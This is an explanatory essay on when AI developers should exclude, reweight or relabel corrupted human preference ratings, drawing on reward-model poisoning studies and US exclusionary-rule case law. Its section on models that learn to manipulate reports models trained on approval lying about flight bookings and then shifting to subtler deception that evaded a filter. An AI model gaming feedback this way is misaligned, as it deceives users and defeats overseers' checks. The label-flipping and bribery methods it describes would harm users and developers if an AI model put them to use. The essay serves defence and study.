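The usual checks may not reveal the problem. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had the corrupted models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. The model trained on 50% swapped labels chose no better than chance, but its own scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers increased.

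Bad ratings can also damage a reward model in one area while its scores elsewhere barely change. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified safety-related features inside reward models and used them to find the preference pairs that mattered most for safety. Flipping a small number of those pairs made the reward models much worse at judging safety but hardly affected their scores on ordinary chat. Removing a small number of the worst pairs improved safety, which is direct evidence for exclusion on grounds of reliability. The team didn't need to know anything about the raters to identify those pairs.

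A developer applying the reliability principle should therefore train one model with the suspect ratings and one without, then compare them on the topics those ratings covered. The comparison needs trusted labels for those topics. An average over all topics could easily stay the same even if the suspect ratings had reversed the model's preference on one of them.

### When something short of exclusion works better

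Excluding every label that looks wrong could remove a large share of a dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic-HH are noisy, or about 125,000 of 321,600. Many of those labels may reflect honest differences of taste. Instead of excluding them all, the paper proposes training reward models with a method that tolerates noise.

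If errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, it can correct for them without finding a single bad label. Let f be the fraction of labels that someone flipped:

true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

In the example with 10% random flips, this gives (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.75, the figure honest raters would give. The formula fails when f is 50%, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, so excluding them loses nothing.

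Giving suspect raters less weight is a cruder fix that works well when they are careless but removes only part of the damage when they are a hostile group. If the 400 hostile labels each count for 0.3, A's share rises from 45% to 450/720, or 62.5%. That puts A back ahead of B but still understates how much people prefer A, whereas exclusion brings the share back to 75%.

Relabelling keeps the comparison and replaces the judgement. It costs more than deletion, so it makes most sense for pairs that are hard to replace, such as close calls or rare safety problems. The new rater should judge the pair afresh, because asking raters to confirm their old labels is a weak check. Wu showed 50 people an answer they had just rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials.

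A more precise method is to estimate each rater's bias and subtract it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add one term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + θ_k × (d_A − d_B))

Here d is 1 if an answer has an attribute the developer has named, such as recommending a certain product, and 0 if it doesn't. Training estimates θ_k, rater k's bias towards that attribute, along with the other parameters.

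Suppose a bribed rater has θ = 2, only answer A recommends the product, and the model currently scores both answers equally. Ordinary training would push the scores apart with a force of 0.5, whichever answer the rater picked. With the bias term, the force is only 0.12 if the rater votes for A, since the bribe already explains that vote, and 0.88 if the rater votes for B, against the bribe. When both answers recommend the product, or neither does, the bias term is zero and the vote counts as usual.

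If the rater picks the product every time, the estimate of θ keeps growing and votes for the product end up with almost no weight. The method then in effect excludes only the corrupted comparisons and keeps the rest of the rater's work.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this on simulated raters whose biases they had set themselves. Ordinary DPO raised the share of answers that a model signed with women's names from half to 96% or more. Their method removed between 81% and 95% of the shift across the attributes and models they tested. The estimated biases closely matched the ones they had set, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. In a test with 227 real annotators, the annotators' preference for long answers made a small model's replies 96 tokens (word fragments) longer, and the method removed about half of that increase.

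The method has two serious limits. First, it corrects only for attributes that the developer has named, so it can't correct for a sponsor the developer doesn't know about. Second, the votes show only how raters differ from each other. If everyone prefers longer answers, the data looks the same whether they share a bias or longer answers really are better, so the developer has to decide how much of the preference to keep.

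Sometimes no particular record is responsible for the problem. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts and compared several remedies. Filtering out the parts of answers that expressed the trait was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits. Other remedies, such as subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, worked more consistently. The team filtered text within answers, so deleting all of one rater's records might work better, provided the developer knows which rater is responsible.

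Exclusion is best when labels carry no information, or when the person behind them may change tactics and make any estimate of their bias unreliable. It is also attractive when honest labels are plentiful, because wrongly dropping some of them adds little error. Dropping 400 honest labels out of 1,000 raises the sampling error in A's share only from about 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, as long as the people who gave them think like everyone else.

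### Losing minority views

Suppose the 400 raters who always choose B are honest people who share a religion or a country and really do prefer it. Their labels would be identical to those in the hostile case, so no calculation on the labels alone could tell the two cases apart. But A's true share would now be 45%, and excluding the 400 would give a false figure of 75%.

There is good evidence that common filters make this mistake. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods of finding spammers from their answers. It used two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers by other means. In one, 19 of the 123 people judging harmful language were spammers. In the other, a survey of crowd workers, 40 of 207 were. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority and left spammers in. On the survey, no filter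 classified people more accurately than removing nobody would have.

The filters are based partly on a mistaken idea of how people cheat, because they look for raters whose answers seem random. Most of the spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which made their answers less random than those of honest raters. Fleisig and colleagues found it best to remove fewer than 5% of raters, because beyond that every method moved the average answer further from the honest one. But spammers made up 15% and 19% of raters, so even a perfect filter that stopped at 5% would catch no more than about a third of them.

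*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues more broadly that teams achieve high agreement scores by removing the people or labels that diverge, then treat the agreement as proof of quality. According to the review, the view that remains tends to be Western, white and male. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does the reverse, training a reward model for a minority group on only the labels that a general reward model disagrees with. These make up between a third and a half of the data, and the model learns the group's preferences more efficiently from them than from the full set.

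Checking whether raters agree with themselves avoids penalising them for disagreeing with others, but it has side effects. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Such inconsistency had little to do with demographic group, so filtering for it probably wouldn't target any particular community. But it was so common that a strict filter would remove typical raters. In one dataset, the median rater gave clearly conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they saw. In another, the more consistent raters scored content as more harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100, so dropping the others would also make the model stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

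The objection is strong against filtering by disagreement, but it doesn't defeat exclusion in general. A rater is compromised because of how they reached a judgement, so a developer should look for evidence of that, such as failed attention checks, work logs, payments from outsiders, or an admission. Disagreement can prompt an investigation but shouldn't decide its outcome.

Evidence about conduct can be skewed too. A rule against very slow or very fast work may disproportionately exclude people reading in a second language. After deciding whom to exclude, a developer should check whether the excluded raters come disproportionately from one group and, if so, recruit honest replacements from it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing raters to reflect the population that the model will serve. Someone has to define that population before measuring reliability, because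 a label that misleads a model meant for one country may be right for a model meant for another.

### The four test cases

Labels copied from the same chatbot are dangerous because they share its errors. Suppose 30% of raters submit the chatbot's choice, and 75% of the others prefer response A to response B. A's overall share rises to 82.5% if the chatbot picks A and falls to 52.5% if it picks B. On every pair the chatbot gets wrong, the copiers have the same effect as a hostile group, and recruiting more of them doesn't average the errors away. Their labels might still be useful as AI preferences if the developer knows which chatbot they came from and counts its choice once, but they don't belong among the human ratings. The developer can discard labels from random clicking, since they contain no information about preferences.

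The developer should also exclude bought labels, at least for comparisons that involve the sponsor's interest. If the developer knows who paid and for what, it can use a bias term and keep the rest of the rater's work. Otherwise, excluding the whole batch is safer, because the rater may have favoured the sponsor in ways that nobody has thought to look for.

A saboteur who reliably picks the worse answer reveals which answer is better, and the correction formula can recover that preference. At f = 100%, an observed share of 25% becomes a true share of 75%. Under a strict reading of the reliability principle, the developer would reverse these labels and keep them. That would be unwise, since few saboteurs are so consistent and one who learned of the policy could start answering honestly. The saboteur who spoke to Cox sometimes chose at random, which leaves less information to recover.

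With swayed labels, the developer should exclude the rating the model won by deception and keep the user's other ratings. Relabelling is better where possible, because a new rater who sees the log of the failed booking can mark down the answer that claimed success. The developer also has to check vulnerable users separately, as the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues showed.

On reliability alone, coerced labels should stay in if they are accurate. Fear or exhaustion may have made the raters careless, so a developer can have trusted raters redo a sample and exclude the batch if the work was careless. Otherwise the 800 comparisons are as useful as any others, and removing them would make the model slightly worse. Anyone who thinks the developer still shouldn't use them needs a reason other than reliability.

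## Deterrence: whose conduct exclusion would change

Even when coerced ratings are accurate, using them may reward whoever coerced the raters. If developers refused to train on such ratings, vendors would have less reason to threaten their workers. Under the deterrence rationale, a developer accepts a slightly worse model to reduce future misconduct.

Excluding ratings deters misconduct only if the person who misbehaves wants the developer to use them. Many compromised raters don't care whether their ratings are used, which is the main difficulty in applying to training data the argument that excluding evidence deters police misconduct.

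### How deterrence became the main rationale

*Mapp* relied on both deterrence and integrity, but deterrence began to dominate with *United States v. Calandra* (1974). Federal agents with a warrant for gambling records had searched John Calandra's business and taken a card that suggested illegal moneylending. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, wanted to question him about it. The lower courts found the search unlawful and excused him from answering, but the Supreme Court reversed.

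Justice Powell wrote that the rule's "prime purpose" is to deter future police misconduct, since exclusion can't restore the victim's privacy. Courts already kept such evidence out of criminal trials, and prosecutors rarely seek an indictment that can't lead to a conviction. He reasoned that barring grand jury questions based on that evidence would add little deterrence. Justice Brennan objected that deterrence was "at best only a hoped-for effect" and that the judges who created the rule had mainly wanted to keep courts from becoming partners in lawbreaking.

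In *United States v. Janis* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning. Los Angeles police had seized gambling evidence unconstitutionally, though in good faith, and the federal government wanted to use it in a civil case. The police already stood to lose such evidence in criminal trials, so the Court thought excluding it from the civil case too would add too little deterrence to justify giving it up. *Janis* is relevant to AI because the police who broke the rules and the officials who wanted the evidence worked for different governments, much as a vendor and a developer are different companies.

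The Supreme Court's *United States v. Leon* (1984) went further and admitted evidence in a criminal trial because the police had reasonably relied on a defective warrant. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), Detroit police had a valid warrant to search Booker Hudson's home, but they waited only three to five seconds after announcing themselves before going in. They found cocaine and a loaded gun. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, called exclusion "our last resort, not our first impulse".

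Scalia reasoned that officers have little temptation to enter too early, because the warrant entitles them to the evidence anyway. Victims can also sue, and police departments discipline their officers more than they used to. He added that a very heavy penalty might make officers wait too long, giving people inside time to destroy evidence or attack them.

In *Herring v. United States* (2009, on FindLaw), Chief Justice Roberts made the officers' fault part of the test for excluding evidence. Their conduct must be deliberate enough for exclusion to deter it, and blameworthy enough for that deterrence to outweigh the harm of excluding the evidence.

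### The argument in five premises

Applied to ratings, the reasoning in these cases comes to something like this:

1. Someone chooses the misconduct and could choose otherwise.
2. That person wants the developer to use the resulting ratings.
3. They expect the developer to discover the misconduct and exclude the ratings, which would remove the benefit.
4. No cheaper sanction would discourage the misconduct equally well.
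5. The misconduct prevented matters more than the data lost.

If all five are true, a developer has a reason to exclude even perfectly accurate ratings. Nobody seems to have measured whether excluding ratings changes how raters or vendors behave, and the evidence on whether exclusion deters police is disputed.

When there is no good evidence either way, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. In his *Leon* dissent, Brennan accused the majority of settling the question in advance by putting that burden on the rule's supporters. A developer that demands proof of deterrence before it excludes anything will probably never exclude anything. Looking at what each person involved stands to gain or lose is more useful.

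### Raters who want the money

Suppose a contractor earns $1 for each of 800 comparisons. Honest work takes 40 hours and random clicking takes two, so a contractor who values an hour at $15 saves $570 worth of time by clicking randomly. If the developer discovers this after paying and deletes the ratings, the contractor loses nothing. Exclusion therefore gives them no reason to work honestly, even if they are certain the developer will find out.

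Withholding the $800 makes cheating unprofitable on average once the chance of discovery is above 71% (570/800). If discovery also means dismissal, and the contractor expects to earn another $5,000 on the project, a chance of about 10% is enough (570/5,800). Cheaper sanctions therefore deter raters who only want the money better than exclusion does.

Hidden test items raise the chance of discovery. Suppose the developer scatters 20 comparisons with obvious answers among the 800 and requires at least 16 correct. A rater who clicks at random would pass about 0.6% of the time, while an honest rater with a 95% chance of getting each one right would fail about 0.3% of the time. The test takes up 2.5% of the rater's work and could easily be worth that time.

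Such a test misses copiers, because chatbots also get obvious comparisons right. To catch them, the developer needs items that chatbots usually get wrong and careful people get right, and these become harder to find as chatbots improve. The developer could also base a bonus on the score that Zhang, Pang and colleagues proposed, which measures what a rater's judgement adds to the chatbot's. In the earlier example, a bonus of $1,000 times the score would pay an honest rater about $170 on average and a copier nothing.

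However, a company that can refuse to pay for suspect ratings and still train on them gets free work every time it accuses a rater. Under a rule of "no pay, no use", the company loses the data when it withholds pay. Exclusion therefore deters false accusations by the company rather than cheating by raters.

### People who want to change the model

A briber cares a great deal whether the developer uses the ratings. Exclusion is one of the few sanctions that can deter a briber whom the developer can't identify, because it takes away what the bribe was meant to buy. Dismissing the bribed rater leaves the briber free to bribe another.

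However, exclusion deters bribery only if discovery is likely. If a company pays $10,000 in bribes and expects a model biased in its favor to bring in $50,000, the bribes are worth paying unless the chance that the feedback will be discovered and excluded is above 80%. The developer would do better to combine exclusion with a lawsuit when it finds out who paid.

Deterring a briber rarely requires excluding more ratings than a developer would already exclude as unreliable. If the bought ratings moved the model towards the sponsor, they were misleading, and the developer already has a reason to drop or correct them. If honest raters would have chosen the same answers, the bribe changed nothing, so replacing the bought ratings with honest ones takes no benefit away from the sponsor. Correcting the ratings with a bias term deters bribery as effectively as deleting all of the rater's work, provided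 the term fully removes the sponsor's advantage.

Saboteurs are less predictable. One who wants to make the model worse may give up if developers reliably remove the damage. The person who told Cox about picking bad answers doubted that it made much difference and did it anyway, so the prospect of exclusion might not have mattered to them. A saboteur who mainly wants to cost the company money could exploit exclusion by rating 800 pairs honestly, collecting the pay, and then falsely confessing to cheating so that the developer throws away good data. A developer should therefore test a sample of the ratings before acting on a confession.

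### Making lies useless

Some training methods are designed to remove the benefit of lying without identifying the liar. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each want the final policy to suit their own preferences. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

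Two existing ways of learning from diverse raters provably fail this test. For one of them, a single strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. For example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else can gain influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

Full protection can greatly reduce the quality of the policy. With k raters, any strategyproof method has a worst case in which the policy satisfies people, on average, at most 1/k as well as the best policy would, which is 2.5% for 40 raters. The proof models training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can give a bad result, because the other raters may want the opposite of what the one rater wants, or both fixed answers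 may be poor.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and, for each feature of an answer, takes the median of those estimates. It then chooses a policy cautiously, allowing for errors in the estimates. Suppose four honest raters' choices imply weights of −1, 0, 0 and 1 for recommending a certain product, while a bribed rater's choices imply 10. The average is 2, but the median is 0. If the bribed rater exaggerates to 100, the average rises to 20 and the median stays at 0.

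The guarantee needs a lot of data from every rater. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater roughly halves the limit on what a liar can gain. An error term also grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must provide about four times as many comparisons to keep the term constant. The proof assumes that preferences are fairly simple and that the developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently, which may not be true of a large language model.

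A median also fails once liars are in the majority, and it can discount an honest minority just as it does a bribed one. It does nothing about careless raters who have no interest in the policy. Other researchers use payments to encourage honesty, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider often impractical. That objection seems too pessimistic for contractors, who are already paid, but it is fair for ordinary users.

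### Vendors and developers

Vendors can prevent misconduct by screening raters, checking their work and treating them decently. Justice Brennan argued in his *Leon* dissent that the exclusionary rule works mainly on institutions, by giving police departments a reason to train and supervise their officers. Justice Ginsburg made a similar point in her *Herring* dissent, writing that the risk of losing evidence encourages managers to monitor their systems and staff.

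For a vendor, the strength of this incentive depends on the contract. If the developer has already paid and can't get a refund, the vendor loses only some goodwill when ratings are excluded. Under Lambert's example of a $500,000 contract with six weekly deliveries, each delivery is worth about $83,000. If 5% of a delivery is tainted, refunding only those ratings would cost the vendor about $4,000, which is too little to justify much checking. If the developer could refuse the whole delivery, the vendor would lose the full $83,000.

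The larger penalty could backfire in the way Scalia feared. A vendor that might lose a whole delivery has a reason to hide problems and to drop honest raters who merely look suspicious. Such caution can be crude, as when Scale AI memos called for removing contributors from entire countries. A moderate penalty, reduced for vendors that report problems themselves, would probably work better.

*Hudson* also suggests excluding ratings only when the vendor's misconduct produced them. The police in that case waited only a few seconds at the door, but that wasn't how they obtained the evidence. Similarly, a vendor that decides to keep its raters' last pay cheque after they finish has wronged them, but it didn't obtain the ratings that way, and a claim for wages is the more fitting remedy. A vendor that threatens people to make them work did obtain the ratings through misconduct.

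A developer that excludes data penalizes itself, so the threat of exclusion is a weak deterrent if the same executives decide whether to buy suspiciously cheap ratings and whether to exclude them afterwards. The threat could still matter inside a large company, where a team under pressure to deliver data may behave differently if another team can reject the data. A promise to customers, a contract or a regulator would make the threat more credible, and regulators can already order companies to delete some models.

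An outside rule of this kind most closely matches the police cases. A developer that knowingly buys coerced ratings wants to use them and gains from their low price, and exclusion would remove that gain. The rule would work even when the ratings are accurate and reliability gives no reason to exclude them. It would also have to cover the vendor's conduct, or developers could leave the threats to their suppliers and claim ignorance.

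### Models that learn to manipulate

Deterrence requires someone to expect a consequence and change their mind because of it. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, training made whatever earned approval more likely, and the model didn't have to consider the risk of losing a thumbs up. A model that could reason about its own training might be deterred, but the results of those experiments don't depend on such reasoning.

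Excluding feedback that the model obtained by manipulation still works, but for a different reason. It stops training from reinforcing the manipulation. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the push on an answer's probability is proportional to its reward minus the average reward. If a lie receives a reward of 1 and the average is 0.6, the push is 0.4 and the lie becomes more likely. If the developer deletes the record, the push is zero. If a better-informed rater changes the reward to 0, the push is −0.6 and the lie becomes less likely.

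So relabelling does more than exclusion, which leaves the lie as likely as it was. The developer has to find the manipulation before doing either. When Williams and colleagues filtered out obvious lies about flight bookings, training favoured a subtler tactic that the filter missed. People who exploit a loophole have usually looked for one, but training can produce a model that exploits one without anyone intending it. Announcing a strict policy therefore won't prevent this, and the developer has to keep checking what the latest version of the model does.

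### The good-faith exception

If exclusion is meant to change behaviour, it is hard to justify when the police behaved reasonably. In 1981 police in Burbank, California, began watching suspected drug dealers after a tip from an informant of unproven reliability. Several prosecutors reviewed the application for a search warrant, and a judge issued the warrant. Police found large quantities of drugs in the searches. Other judges later ruled that the application hadn't established good enough grounds for a search.

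The Supreme Court admitted the evidence in *Leon*. Justice White reasoned that the mistake was the judge's, and that an officer can't normally be expected to second-guess a judge. He also thought excluding the evidence would have little influence on judges, because they have no stake in whether the prosecution wins. This became the good-faith exception, although it depends on what a well-trained officer would have known rather than on the officer's sincerity.

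The Court said the exception doesn't apply if the officer misled the judge knowingly or recklessly, if the judge abandoned any pretence of neutrality, or if the warrant or the grounds for it were so plainly inadequate that no reasonable officer would have relied on them. An officer also can't use the exception by getting a warrant on flimsy grounds and then sending colleagues who don't know how it was obtained to do the search.

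Later cases extended the exception to arrests based on other people's record-keeping errors. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), police arrested a man because their computer listed a warrant that was no longer valid, and the Court blamed a court clerk for the error. In *Herring*, the police had made the error. Officers in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a neighbouring county whether Bennie Dean Herring had any outstanding warrants. The database showed one, so they arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within 15 minutes, a clerk discovered the warrant had been recalled five months earlier.

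The Court voted five to four to admit the evidence, because the error was isolated carelessness only indirectly connected to the arrest. According to the opinion on FindLaw, exclusion would still be appropriate for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and sometimes for repeated or systemic carelessness. Ginsburg replied that liability for negligence also makes people take more care. She noted that the department seemed to have no routine for checking its database.

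*Davis v. United States* (2011) concerned a search that police made before the law changed. After a traffic stop, police handcuffed a passenger, Willie Davis, for giving a false name, searched the car and found his revolver. According to FindLaw's summary, the search complied with the appeals court's precedents at the time. The UNC School of Government's *Davis v. United States* explains that evidence remains admissible when police follow binding precedent that a court later overrules.

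The exception also came up in the Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 metres of the building. The data led them to Okello Chatrie. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the data because the police had acted in good faith. An appeals panel upheld the result on the ground that no search had occurred instead, and the full appeals court then split evenly on that question.

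The Supreme Court agreed to review only whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment. In June 2026 it held that acquiring the data was a search. Dreeben (2026), in *Unpacking the Supreme Court’s Chatrie Decision*, notes that the Court left the validity of the warrant to the lower courts. The decision therefore neither approves nor rejects the trial judge's use of the good-faith exception. But police can no longer reasonably assume that collecting such data isn't a search.

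### A developer that found out too late

Suppose a developer trains a model and then learns that some of the ratings were tainted. If those ratings misled the model, the developer's good faith doesn't justify keeping them. The drugs in *Leon* were real whatever the officers believed, but a bribed rater's false choice is still false even if the developer had every reason to trust it. The good-faith exception can excuse a developer from excluding ratings only when the purpose of excluding them is deterrence.

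On that ground, a developer that made reasonable checks deserves some latitude. It already did what we would want other developers to do, so forcing it to discard the model would teach it little. A fairly close parallel to *Davis* would be a developer that used a standard spam filter before Fleisig and colleagues showed how badly such filters can perform. Penalising that choice in hindsight would be harsh, though continuing to rely on the filter would be harder to excuse.

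A vendor's assurance that its ratings are clean isn't equivalent to a warrant, because the vendor profits from the sale, while the judge in *Leon* had no stake in the case. An independent auditor's approval would be closer to one. Repeated problems also weaken a developer's claim that it relied on the vendor in good faith. If its contractors say that "tons" of people have been caught using AI, the developer can't reasonably treat the next case as isolated or unexpected.

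The latitude should also end when the developer learns of the problem, because any further use of the tainted ratings would be knowing. The officers in *Herring* couldn't undo an arrest they had already made, but a developer chooses its data for every training run. It could reasonably keep the existing model, subject to reliability checks, and still leave the tainted ratings out of the next one.

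### Rewarding ignorance or punishing honesty

Brennan warned in *Leon* that a good-faith exception would "put a premium on police ignorance of the law". The same objection applies to a good-faith exception for developers, because a developer that never investigates its raters can always say it didn't know they were compromised.

The majority replied that good faith is incompatible with shutting one's eyes to possible illegality. By that standard, a developer that didn't know could still lose the excuse if it should have known. But the standard helps only if there is some agreement about what the developer should have done. If nobody in the industry checks how vendors treat raters, a developer that doesn't check either looks reasonable. A fixed minimum set of checks, such as hidden test items, a look at pay records and a way for raters to complain, would avoid this problem. Ginsburg's argument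 about negligence is also stronger here than in *Herring*, because these checks cost little compared with training a model and developers have time to make them.

The opposite worry is that compulsory exclusion would discourage developers from looking. Let a be the cost of an audit, p the chance that the ratings are tainted, C the cost of excluding them and retraining, and q the chance that outsiders would uncover the problem anyway. If an audit always finds the taint, the expected costs are:

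with an audit: a + p × C

without an audit: p × q × C

Auditing always costs the developer more than not auditing, because q, the chance that outsiders discover a problem, can't be more than 1. For example, if an audit costs $50,000, the chance of taint is 10%, exclusion costs $2 million and outsiders would discover 5% of problems, the developer expects to pay $250,000 with an audit and $10,000 without one. The police can't avoid exclusion as easily by not looking for violations, because defendants look for illegal searches themselves.

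One response is to be lenient with developers that investigate and report what they find. Suppose such a developer may keep its model and only has to drop the ratings from future training, at a cost of $100,000. Its expected cost with an audit falls to $60,000, which is still more than the $10,000 it expects to pay without one, so leniency isn't enough on its own. If outsiders would discover half of all problems, however, a developer that doesn't audit expects to pay $100,000, and the audit is cheaper. An extra penalty for failing to audit would have a similar effect, as would requiring audits by someone outside the company.

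Developers have their own reason to look for copied and bought ratings, which make their models worse. The calculation leaves out the benefit of finding these ratings, which may often be large enough to justify an audit. But a developer gains nothing from discovering that accurate ratings were coerced. A protected way for raters to report threats to someone outside the company would therefore matter most in those cases, because it raises the chance of discovery without relying on the developer to look.

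## What studies of police searches show about deterrence and lost cases

The closest available evidence on deterrence comes from decades of attempts to measure whether the exclusionary rule changes how the police behave.

Justice Murphy of the Supreme Court made the first recorded attempt to measure the exclusionary rule's effect on police in 1949, when only some states had the rule. He asked 38 large cities how they trained their police in the law of searches, received 26 replies, and described 11. He concluded that the rule worked because cities that had it trained their officers more. In *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, Oaks (1970) pointed out that training is only a first step and matters only if officers then behave differently.

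### Police records before and after Mapp

Oaks, a law professor in Chicago, gathered the existing evidence and added his own. He compared Cincinnati police records from before and after 1961, when *Mapp* imposed the rule on Ohio. If officers had relied on illegal searches and then stopped, arrests should have fallen for crimes that are hard to prove without physical evidence. Arrests and convictions for narcotics and weapons hardly changed after the decision. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year to 308, but the police had already been making fewer gambling raids since 1959.

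Oaks's figures from Cincinnati may show only that a rule nobody enforces has no effect. *Is the Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?* (Canon, 1974) describes research by the political scientist Michael Ban, who studied court and police records in Cincinnati and Boston. Defendants in Cincinnati rarely asked judges to suppress evidence, which Ban attributed to lawyers who didn't know the rule and judges who defied it. The city's police therefore had little reason to fear losing evidence. Police in Boston changed at least one practice after *Mapp*. Judges there issued about 100 search warrants a year before the decision and nearly 1,000 by 1963.

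Oaks counted how often Chicago defendants got evidence suppressed. Suppression ended the case for 76% of gambling defendants in 1950 and 45% in a sample from 1969. For narcotics, the figure rose from 19% to 33%. Illinois had adopted the rule long before 1950, so these figures don't compare policing before and after it. Oaks thought that police who took the law seriously would lose far fewer cases. Spiotto (1973), in *Search and Seizure*, used similar records and argued that if the rule deterred illegal searches, requests to suppress evidence should have become less common. Between 1950 and 1970 they became more common in narcotics and gun cases. He also found that courts and prosecutors told the police little about which searches had caused problems, which would make it hard for officers to learn from them.

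However, the number of such requests depends on lawyers as well as police. During the 1960s the Supreme Court gave poor defendants a right to a lawyer, and *Mapp* made the rule famous. Either change could have produced more requests even if the police had searched no more people illegally. Local procedure can also affect how many requests judges grant. Chicago judges granted 97% of requests to suppress evidence in narcotics cases, while judges in Washington, D.C., granted 25% in minor cases and 16% in serious ones. Oaks warned against concluding that the Washington police were more careful, because prosecutors there dropped some weak cases before any judge saw them.

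Columbia law students compared minor narcotics arrests in New York in the six months before *Mapp* with those in the same months a year later. Arrests by the specialist Narcotics Bureau fell from 1,468 to 726. Its officers reported finding drugs hidden on the suspect in 35% of the earlier arrests (about 510) and 3% of the later ones (about 20). This looks like deterrence, since officers usually have to search a suspect to find hidden drugs.

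Uniformed officers made about as many arrests as before, 330 compared with 316. They reported finding drugs hidden on the suspect in 9% of arrests, down from 31%. In 40%, up from 28%, they reported that the suspect had dropped the drugs or was visibly holding them, so no search was needed. The students concluded that uniformed police were inventing grounds for arrest. Some police and prosecutors gave Oaks a lawful explanation. They said officers without a warrant had started rushing at suspects, hoping to panic them into throwing the drugs away.

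Oaks concluded that the data gave little support to the claim that the rule deters illegal searches, though they didn't disprove it. He still wanted to replace the rule with an effective right to sue the police. Canon replied that the evidence was too thin, and of the wrong kind, to justify abandoning a national policy. He also doubted that lawsuits would be an effective replacement. In Vancouver, where people could sue but courts didn't exclude illegally obtained evidence, he interviewed police officials and defence lawyers, and none of them could remember a recent successful claim.

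Canon's criticism of the data seems right. The New York figures are better evidence than the Chicago ones because they cover officers' conduct before the rule applied. They suggest that some officers searched less and others changed their stories.

### Crime rates in the states that had to change

*Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, by Raymond Atkins and Rubin, instead compares states by whether *Mapp* forced them to change their rules. When the Supreme Court decided the case, 24 states already excluded illegally obtained evidence, so they can serve as a comparison for the 24 that admitted it and had to change. Crime rose in the states that had to change, mostly in smaller cities. The study's abstract reports increases ranging from 3% for larceny to 30% for assault.

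If *Mapp* caused these increases, the rule must have changed what police did, so a critic who accepts this finding can't also say that the rule has no influence on them. The study's economic model assumes that officers who can no longer use the results of an illegal search will switch to methods they consider less effective.

However, it is hard to explain this way why assault shows the largest increase. Oaks noted that physical evidence taken from the accused is vital in narcotics, weapons and gambling cases but not in assault cases, where defendants rarely ask to suppress anything. The rule should therefore have only a small effect on assault. Perhaps fewer street searches left more people carrying weapons. Or the states without the rule may have differed from the others in ways that affected violent crime in the 1960s, in which case *Mapp* may have had little to do with the increase.

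### How many cases the rule loses

Chief Justice Burger complained in a 1971 dissent, which Canon quotes, that the exclusionary rule had released "countless guilty criminals." Several researchers have since counted how many defendants went free because of the rule.

*Is the Evidence in on the Exclusionary Rule?* (Geller, 1981) reports on a study of federal prosecutions in the late 1970s by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The study found that illegal searches accounted for 0.4% of the cases federal prosecutors declined and about 0.7% of those dismissed after prosecution had begun. The National Institute of Justice's *The Effects of the Exclusionary Rule* (1982) found that from 1976 to 1979, California prosecutors rejected 4,130 felony arrests (arrests for serious crimes) because of search problems. These made up 4.8% of all the felony arrests they rejected, 12 times the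 federal figure for declined cases, and the institute called this a major impact.

Davies (1983), in *Hard Look at What We Know (and Still Need to Learn)*, called that claim misleading and exaggerated. Prosecutors accept most arrests, so a percentage of rejected arrests is a poor measure of the percentage of all arrests. Davies calculated that California prosecutors rejected 0.8% of all felony arrests because of illegal searches. Combined with the percentage in the claim, this implies that they rejected about one felony arrest in six, nearly always for some other reason. Adding the cases lost at later stages brought his estimate to 2.35%, which he considered on the high side.

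Other researchers started from court files. Nardulli's *Societal Cost of the Exclusionary Rule* (1983) covered 7,500 cases in nine medium-sized counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Defendants asked to suppress physical evidence in fewer than 5% of them. The prosecution lost 46 cases because evidence was excluded, including those lost under the separate rules on confessions and identifications. Uchida and Bynum's *Search Warrants, Motions to Suppress, and "Lost Cases"* (1991) followed cases that began with a search warrant in seven cities. After suppressing evidence, courts freed 21 defendants, who faced charges such as possessing cocaine or less than an ounce of marijuana.

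| Source | Lost cases as a share of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Accounting Office, in Geller | Cases federal prosecutors declined | 0.4% |
| National Institute of Justice | Felony arrests California prosecutors rejected | 4.8% |
| Davies, prosecutors' rejections only | All California felony arrests | 0.8% |
| Davies, all stages | All California felony arrests | 2.35% |
| Nardulli | Criminal court cases in nine counties | 0.6% |
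| Uchida and Bynum | Defendants in search warrant cases | 1.5% |

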